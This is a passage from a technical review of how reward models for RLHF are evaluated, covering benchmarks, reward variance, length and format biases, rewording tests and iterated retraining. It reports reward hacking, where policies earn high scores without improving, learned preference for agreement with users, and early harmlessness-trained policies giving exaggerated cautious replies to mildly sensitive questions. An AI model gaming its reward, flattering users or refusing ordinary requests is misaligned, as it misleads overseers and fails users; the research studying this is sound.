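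The other half of the benchmark avoids this problem by using questions that a program can check. For each of 2,555 prompts, the team sampled 32 responses from one of four language models and tested whether reward models preferred the correct ones. Athene-RM-70B correctly ranked 69% of the pairs of right and wrong answers on average, but only 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the programming problems, two well-known reward models scored below 50%, and many models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Frick and colleagues argue that choosing among 32 samples moves a policy about as far as RLHF does. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 2.5 nats for 32 samples, far less than the 18 nats for Stiennon and colleagues' final small policy.

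These results don't show how one reward model's accuracy changes between pairs from an older model and pairs from a newer, stronger one. The closest result is from Zhang and colleagues, whose unrefined rubrics scored 66.2% on a weaker model's pairs and 40.3% on a stronger model's. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect votes again at any time with newer models. Testing the same reward model on the old and new votes would be a simple way to see whether its accuracy falls as responses improve.

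### Unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one open reward model on text unlike its training data. They took the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues and translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
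|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, while unfamiliar prompts reduced it by only 2.0. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a reward model gives 80% probability to its preferred response in each of 100 pairs and is right in 65, the gap for those pairs is 15 points.

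In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced varying numbers of words. With light changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. Translated summaries gave similar results to lightly changed ones.

This is worrying because an optimised policy's outputs usually move away from the training data gradually. If overconfidence is worst just outside the training range, low confidence would be a poor warning sign when the policy first leaves it. But LeVine and colleagues made summaries unfamiliar without making them better, and scrambling made them worse. Better answers may have more in common with the best training responses than scrambled text does.

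Of all these benchmarks, only some contain pairs that could plausibly test ranking above the training range:

| Benchmark or test | How the responses in a pair differ | Bearing on above-range pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Often a strong model's response against a weak model's, or correct against faulty | Little: closer to crossing pairs |
| RM-Bench | Correct against incorrect, mostly from the same strong model | Tests for errors in polished responses, not degrees of excellence |
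| RMB | Judges preferred one of several responses | Possible, but limited by the judges |
| RewardBench 2 | One good response against three flawed ones, except for ties | Little, apart from the ties |
| RMGAP | Different styles for different users | None: tests taste |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | Two popular models' responses, as ranked by a user | Some, for reward models trained on weaker responses |
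| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable questions | Correct against incorrect, from the same model | Tests for errors only |
| Translated or scrambled summaries | The original pair in unfamiliar text | None: the responses are no better |

### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They used each of nine reward models to choose preferred responses to 8,000 prompts, from 16 samples per prompt by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained one copy of that model on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy using a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models in 12,190 votes.

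Five of the nine trained policies scored above the untrained model's rating of 1,178, and the one trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1,216. The other four were also trained with well-regarded reward models, but scored between 1,172 and 1,176, too close to the untrained model's rating to tell apart.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of the final ratings, and the team reports a correlation of 0.77 for its benchmark. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. However, the study included only nine reward models, so the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The negative result for RewardBench may be partly due to selection, because the team chose reward models that already scored well on it, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see.

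The predictor and the outcome also partly overlap, because both came from votes on Chatbot Arena, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to performance with Chatbot Arena users but a less certain one elsewhere.

A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training, even if the reward model's average score is high.

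Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but less strongly with those of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also worked much better when the reward model came from the same family of language models as the policy, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score is not always the right choice.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

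Several studies reported that more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better policies, a finding sometimes called the accuracy paradox. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses to a prompt, with gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and uses the rest of its scale for responses the policy almost never writes. It ranks every response correctly. But reinforcement learning raises a response's probability according to how far its score is above the policy's average. If the three responses are equally likely, the best one scores only 0.001 above average, compared with 0.3 under the gold reward, so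 the policy barely changes.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model can train the policy faster because it scores a single good response much higher than everything else.

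The paradox does not apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the gaps between its scores. In the Schrödinger's cat example, best-of-n would have picked the correct answer over the short wrong one even if it had scored only 0.01 higher.

To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and off-policy responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

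| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate and slow, so they illustrate the theorem but are weaker evidence of how common the problem is.

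The third row is more relevant to ordinary practice. Public benchmarks consist of off-policy responses. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the best of the learned ones on such responses, but the worst on those it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without improving.

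The advantage of a less accurate reward model was also temporary. Policies trained on some proxies beat those trained on the gold reward for the first few passes over the data, but with longer training their gold reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more for taking a policy far beyond its starting quality than for improving it quickly.

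The theorem also suggests that a reward model could fail on responses better than any it was trained on without misranking them. If it has only learned to detect the faults of ordinary responses, it may give all excellent responses nearly the same score. Best-of-n could still use whatever correct order remained, but reinforcement learning would get little signal from the scores, and a benchmark that counts correctly ranked pairs would not reveal the problem.

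### Mistakes that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, classifies a reward model's mistakes by their effect on reinforcement learning. A mistake about a response that scores below the policy's average is usually harmless, because training makes that response rarer anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on it.

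The paper turns this into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. As a policy improves, its average score rises, so the measure ignores more mistakes about poor responses but still counts those among high-scoring ones. In tests with 13 reward models and four small policies, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

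The paper also proves that mistakes about responses the starting policy rarely writes have little effect. At first sight this conflicts with the argument that errors about rare, excellent responses matter most. The conflict disappears when we look at the condition in the proof. For the mistakes to change the trained policy by no more than ε, the starting probability of the misjudged responses must be at most

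2ε / (Δ·e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the size of the largest mistake, B is a constant that depends on how the policy represents responses, and T is the length of training. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in 7,400 for T = 0.5 and about one in 1.1 million for T = 1. If the policy writes a response once in 100,000 attempts, a mistake about that response is guaranteed to be harmless in the shorter run but not in the longer one. A policy needs long training to produce outputs that it almost never wrote at the start, so the guarantee no longer covers the responses most likely to lie above the training range.

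## What surface features do reward models reward instead of quality?

If all the responses to a prompt are competent, they mostly lack the faults that separated good training examples from bad ones. They still differ in length, format and tone, so a reward model that gives even modest weight to those features will rank the responses largely by them.

The earlier example of substance and word counts showed this for single pairs. For the general case, suppose that a score is the sum of a part that follows substance and a part that follows surface, and that the differences between two responses in each part are independent and normally distributed. Let k be the typical size of the substance differences divided by the typical size of the surface differences. The reward model then picks the response with more substance with probability

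1/2 + arctan(k)/π

In training data with many poor responses, k might be 3, which gives 90% accuracy. If the policy improves until the substance differences are only a third as large as the surface ones, k is 1/3 and accuracy drops to 60%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The formula assumes that surface features are unrelated to quality, but in training data they often correlate with it, which is how they get their weight.

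### Length, format and flattery

Reward models can learn a preference for length from the people who label their training data. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a shared prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. The story with more upvotes was longer in 65% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer story would match the label that often.

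A small reward model trained on 1.03 million such pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. The team then discarded pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. A reward model trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs, about a twenty-fourth of the data, did better. This is partly because the team had balanced the test pairs for length in the same way, so a reward model that favoured length was bound to look worse.

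Format can be an even easier cue. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in every maths item of RewardBench, the correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect response puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. So more than 20 percentage points of a reward model's accuracy on these items can come from recognising the answer's format. RM-Bench, described earlier, showed a similar weakness when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

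Flattery is harder to measure because agreeing with a user is often correct. A clean test needs users who state false beliefs, and none of the changes in reWordBench adds a false belief. An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows how easily a reward model can learn to reward agreement. The researchers took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, and labelled the agreeing ones as better. Ordinary reward models trained on these labels scored agreement higher on every unseen prompt, even when the researchers reworded the replies. The labels were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary labels reward flattery. But if raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, that preference is the kind of simple pattern that generalises well.

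### Rewording without changing the meaning

Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which of the two responses is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of a text or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back. For code, they renamed variables or wrote the comment "bad" after every line of both programs. Most changes apply to both responses in a pair, so any loss of style should hurt both about equally.

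One study tested how 28 changes to the input affected ten leading reward models: seven with a scoring head (a layer that outputs the score) and three that ask a language model to choose between two responses. Large and small models of both types lost a lot of accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. The worst losses usually came from the more hostile changes, such as putting the correct answer in the prompt and telling the model to ignore it, but natural changes also caused large losses. The scoring-head model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

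The altered responses are no better than the originals, so this tests how reward models handle unfamiliar wording, not whether they can rank responses better than any they were trained on. But if a paraphrase can change a score by more than the gap between two excellent answers, the ranking of those answers depends partly on their wording.

### When the score is a probability

Instead of adding a scoring head to a language model, engineers can read a reward directly off the probabilities that the model gives to a response. The score is then

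β·ln(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation, which Frick and colleagues used to train their policies, treats a policy as a reward model of this kind. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two types, trained on the same data with the same loss, and finds that the probability-based type leans more heavily on the particular words in a response.

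A small example shows why. Suppose that a model can answer a yes-or-no question with four words, and that training teaches it that "Yes" is better than "No". The probabilities always have to add up to 100%, so a plausible update looks like this:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 69.7% | 0.56 |
| Sure | 30% | 19.2% | −0.45 |
| No | 20% | 4.7% | −1.45 |
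| Never | 10% | 6.4% | −0.45 |

If a reward model scores a response by the probability it assigns to the words, training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowers the score of "Sure" exactly as much as that of "Never", even though "Sure" means almost the same as "Yes". The paper proves that, for one-word responses, when training leaves the model's internal representations fixed, accuracy on words that never appeared in training stays at 50% however long training continues. A reward model with a scoring head computes its score from those representations, so it gives "Sure" a similar score to "Yes" if their representations are close.

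Probability-based reward models can do worse than guessing on longer responses, because the original wording and its paraphrases split the same probability. In the agreement experiment, they ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, compared with 100% for reward models with a scoring head.

The gap is smaller on realistic data. The researchers trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The scoring head was usually more accurate, although it lost accuracy too. When the subject changed from general chat to maths or code, the probability-based type did as well or better, so its weakness concerns wording rather than every kind of unfamiliar input.

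Some researchers have suggested that probability-based reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The paper tests this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The probability-based models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for models with a scoring head, but could not produce a single correct one.

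### Expert writing against model writing

Comparing expert human prose with model text is the most direct way to test whether a reward model recognises something better than the text it learned from. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five sets of comparisons into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 judgements. One set pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with imitations that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a summary of the content and style. Another pairs such authors' paragraphs with imitations by students on creative-writing master's courses. A third compares model drafts with edited versions, and a fourth consists of ordinary users' votes on creative writing by models. The fifth ranks *New Yorker* stories against model-written ones and is included only in the table's last column.

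| Judge | Author against model | Author against student | Drafts and edits | Users' votes | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 37.8% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 39.8% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 90.3% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100% | 47.3% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
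| Best reward model trained on expert edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

Some leading models scored close to 50% overall, but they were not guessing. GPT-4o chose the imitation over the author's text 92.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell the two apart.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compare a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, with a language model's version. Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours where the staff treated her party with contempt. In the model's version, the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". When asked which was better, the model chose its own paragraph and praised its emotional depth. It seems to have rewarded the paragraph for stating its meaning outright, though many editors would cut that statement.

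The Skywork reward model chose the author over the machine 90.3% of the time, so not every judge is drawn to model prose. But it chose the author over the student only 34.0% of the time, despite scoring 93% on RewardBench. Nobody compared the individual paragraphs in either set. The researchers assumed that the award-winning author's version was better, which is reasonable on average but could be wrong for any one pair.

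For a reward model trained on chat responses, the authors' paragraphs are plausibly better than any response it saw in training. They also differ in that a human wrote them. This difference matters, since Pangram, a detector that estimates only whether a machine wrote a text, beat every language model and general reward model in the table.

### What expert edits teach

The best reward model in the table learned from 1,000 paragraphs written by models, each paired with a professional writer's edit, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for both versions. Its 99.8% accuracy in ranking authors above models may partly come from detecting machine prose, since a human had edited the better text in every training pair. The comparison between authors and students is more informative because humans wrote both texts, and both are probably better than most of the edited machine paragraphs, so these pairs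 come close to testing the model above its training range. The reward model ranked 67.3% of them correctly. With only 150 distinct pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 75%, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

Before scoring expert prose, the team retrained their reward model instead of relying on this extrapolation, noting that it had not fully learned to reward better human writing. The retraining used 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students, all labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and language models working from short prompts medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Retraining extended the range of quality in the training data, so these scores don't test whether the model can rank writing above that range. Because the labels depended on who wrote each paragraph,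 the model could also reach a low loss by learning features typical of award-winning authors, which may or may not be what makes their paragraphs good.

Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each of 100 first drafts by language models: the draft itself, a random edit of it by a model, and whichever of 20 edits the original reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The reward model and an individual writer agreed 80% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by more than 3 points, but only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less. The reward model was therefore little better than chance when its scores were close, even though these texts are edited machine prose much like its training examples.

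### Good writing against competent writing

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to isolate literary quality. Twenty language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote responses to prompts in eight genres, from poetry to product manuals. The researchers removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative and good enough to publish. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses.

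Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The team concludes that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect errors. The four reward models varied, though. One reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is well above chance for that many pairs, and another had been built for maths. Two of the reward models also have identical results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but dropping one of them would raise the reward models' average only to 53.5%.

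Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, but not uniformly:

| Reasoning reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The headline figure of 81.8% is for one reward model in one language, and the six figures average 64.6%. Reasoning alone can't be the explanation, because OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% on the English pairs.

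The benchmark is meant to hold length equal, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. Even so, a preference for longer texts should have helped the reward models here. Their poor results suggest that they have other misleading preferences, or that what they learned about length in chat doesn't carry over to stories and poems.

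In the typical English pair, machines wrote both texts, and a publishable one ranks above a competent one. The benchmark therefore resembles the outputs of an improving policy more closely than a comparison with Ernaux's writing does. For reward models trained on the output of older, weaker models, the publishable text is probably better than any response they were trained on, but nobody has scored those responses on the same scale to confirm this.

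### From readers' votes to machine-written stories

The results in LitBench are more encouraging. Fein and colleagues used only stories with at least ten upvotes, and paired them only when the more popular story was the newer one, so that longer exposure couldn't explain its lead. Their best reward model, trained on stories posted before 2023, agreed with readers on 78% of 2,480 later pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training, agreed on 73%. Reward models that wrote out an explanation before choosing did worse, agreeing on only 72%.

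Those test stories come from the same forum as the training stories, so most lie inside the training range. For a harder test, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 online workers to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time.

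That is weak evidence of skill, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. It may also mean that the stories were similar in quality. The machine-written stories differ in kind from the training data, but nobody rated them against the Reddit stories, so we don't know whether they were better.

### Training the biases down

If a reward model gives surface features too much weight, engineers can try to reduce it. In the formula at the start of this section, halving that weight doubles k. If k starts at 1/3, accuracy rises from 60% to 69%.

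Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training response and added a penalty for any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. They compared the result with standard training on the four parts of RewardBench and on the reworded versions:

| Part of the benchmark | Standard, original text | Standard, reworded | Paraphrase penalty, original text | Paraphrase penalty, reworded |
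|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with kinds of rewording that were absent from the reward model's training, such as typos. On hard chat, it roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the reworded text. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting had inflated the original scores, which is plausible given the box-and-heading pattern in the maths items. When they used the two reward models to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose examples for further training, a language-model judge preferred the outputs from the more robust one in up to 59% of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct,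 had also written the paraphrases, so its judgments and the paraphrases may reflect some of the same tendencies.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute reward models' poor robustness to extreme scores. A scoring head multiplies the internal representation of a response by fixed weights, so a response whose representation is unusually large can get an extreme score. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this because it constrains only the differences between scores. The team added a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to zero, which discourages outliers. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose by more than 5%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers 40% shorter than one trained with the ordinary version, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, was 7%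 higher. Much of the extra length was therefore padding, at least in ordinary chat.

Another method is to generate the difficult comparisons deliberately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds machine-written training pairs, some differing in one aspect of substance and others only on the surface. These pairs serve the same purpose as the earlier comparison in which a shorter answer with more substance wins.

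All of these methods remove wrong reasons for preferring a response without adding right ones. The formula gives 100% accuracy when the weight on surface is zero only because it assumes that the rest of the score measures substance perfectly. If a reward model wasn't trained on examples of what distinguishes an excellent answer from a good one, removing its preference for length leaves it little basis for ranking them.

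Length can also contribute to quality. A story may need room to develop, and a medical answer that covers more of the relevant risks will usually be longer. The annotators who scored texts for WritingPreferenceBench preferred longer ones on average, even though the team was trying to exclude length. Balancing the training data, as Fein and colleagues did, discards any information that length carries about quality.

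### Telling surface from substance

One way to test whether a reward model prefers longer responses is to measure its accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A model that ranks 85% of the first group and 35% of the second correctly averages 60% if the groups are equal in size, but that average doesn't show the cause. The same split works for formatting or for agreement with the user's stated opinion. It is most informative on pairs that people judge to be close in quality.

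A reward model should also beat a rule that ignores quality. Picking the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes that Frick and colleagues collected, and the AI detector reached 65.0% on the Writing Quality benchmark. A score near those levels is weak evidence that a reward model measures more than surface features.

Researchers can also change the substance in small steps and keep everything else the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with model drafts that writers had improved, with about eight edits each, and applied those edits one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model was trained only on untouched drafts and finished versions.

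Changing the words while keeping the meaning fixed is a good test for maths, code and factual answers but a poor one for literature. A paraphrase of Ernaux's paragraph can keep every fact and lose what made it good, and a reward model trained to score the two alike would learn to ignore the difference.

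## Does fresh preference data correct the scores of better outputs?

Comparisons between excellent answers could teach a reward model things that weakening its preference for length can't. A trained policy writes excellent answers more often than its starting policy does, so in iterated RLHF, engineers train a policy, ask people to compare its new outputs, retrain the reward model with those comparisons, and repeat.

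Fresh preference data can correct the scores of the outputs that people compare, but the corrected scores can still be wrong for the outputs that the next policy writes. In the earlier example of substance and word counts, after seven comparisons, any score that gave a point of substance between 3 and 4 times the weight of 100 words still ranked (6, 900) above the better answer, (7, 500). Suppose that the trained policy writes those two answers and a judge picks (7, 500). The new comparison requires a > 4b, which rules out all of those scores. But if the next policy writes (10, 600) and (9, 1,200), a score with a = 4.5 and b = 1 gives the better answer 51 and the worse one 52.5.

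### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran this loop at the AI company Anthropic, with new policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. Their comparisons came in three batches:

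| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Starting policy | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n | Usually the best of 16 replies from the starting policy, chosen by a reward model trained on the base batch | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 67% |

In each round, the team pooled the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing to train the previous ones. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so crowdworkers talked to several versions of the policy at once.

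Little else kept the policy close to the reward model's training data. The team multiplied the KL divergence by only 0.001 before subtracting it from the score, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 points. When two outputs' scores differ by 0.1 points, the reward model predicts only a 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

### Why the team wanted fresh comparisons

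Before the online batch was complete, Bai and colleagues tested how far they could trust a fixed reward model. They split the base and best-of-n comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its outputs with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other one. Larger reward models were more robust.

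This test finds only some of the mistakes because the two reward models learned from the same kinds of replies and the same crowdworkers. Any bias they share, such as a preference for length, raises both scores equally. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two may fail in the same ways, so people's judgements could have started to diverge from the scores well before 150,000 samples.

The team also measured accuracy only on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Besides the scarce examples and narrow gaps already described for above-range pairs, they suggest that good replies may be harder to judge. New comparisons directly address only the shortage of data, which the team believed made the high scores unreliable.

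The project's harmlessness data shows what can happen when the top of the range is missing. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two replies. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and the data contained almost no sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Early policies reached the upper end of the harmlessness scores in the data, while their helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range. Many of these policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any slightly sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

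Bai and colleagues partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. The contrast between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fits the idea that overoptimisation happens when the training data lacks examples of the best replies. But refusing is much easier to learn than being helpful, so the policy would have reached the top of the harmlessness range sooner anyway.

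### What five weeks of updates achieved

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on the base and best-of-n comparisons. The final reward model also scored each batch of replies higher than the one before.

The accuracy figures in the table are more informative. The final reward model was trained on data from all three batches, yet it ranked 74% of unseen base pairs correctly and only 67% of the online ones. Good replies are therefore harder to rank even when the model doesn't have to extrapolate. If a reward model trained only on the base batch ranked 65% of the online pairs correctly, fresh data would have had little left to correct, because the final model reached only 67% on those pairs. Comparing the 65% with the 74% on base pairs would make the first model's extrapolation look worse than it was.

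Fresh comparisons didn't make the scores fully reliable. Bai and colleagues checked the scores against crowdworkers' choices between different versions of a policy. The policies improved significantly during training, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's outputs.

### Four simulated rounds

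Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge to track the gold reward throughout. They used AlpacaFarm, a framework for studying RLHF with simulated feedback, and took a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

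In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold reward even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

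The team compared several ways to run the loop:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds, an equal sample from each round, or only the latest | All rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models. With larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the result of pooling all the data |
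| Where the policy starts each round | The original model, the previous policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

Pooling earlier comparisons with the latest ones may help because a policy that restarts from the original model writes ordinary responses first and better ones later. The reward model has to rank both kinds, and the latest comparisons cover only the better ones.

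Correcting the scores isn't always enough to correct the policy, because the result also depends on which model each round of training starts from. When each policy continued from the previous one, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. When the data was combined in the same way but each policy restarted from the original model, the policies improved every round. A policy that continues from the previous one keeps the behaviours it learned by exploiting earlier reward models. Its outputs also become less varied, which leaves a better reward model fewer good responses to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the original and previous policies gave steady gains on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover. Restarting avoids these problems, but the policy has to make all of its progress again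 in every round.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on the same scale. In each round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of output in the reward model's training data. They moved apart again as the policy went further, fastest in the first round. Similarly, in the example with (10, 600) and (9, 1,200), a corrected score failed again on the next policy's answers.

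Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable", a term from research on predictions that change what they predict, if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produced would give back the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches this point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. RLHF generally breaks that condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different best policy. Repeated retraining may still reach a stable reward model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

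The experiment's small scale could exaggerate the benefit of new data. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than guessing. Any extra comparisons might have helped at that point, including more comparisons of the original policy's responses.

### Fresh outputs or more labels?

If an old reward model already ranked better outputs well, refreshing it with preference data on those outputs would add little. But refreshing also increases the number of comparisons, so an improvement may come from the extra data rather than from correcting wrong scores on the new outputs. To tell which, a team has to compare the refreshed reward model with one trained on the same number of labels for old outputs.

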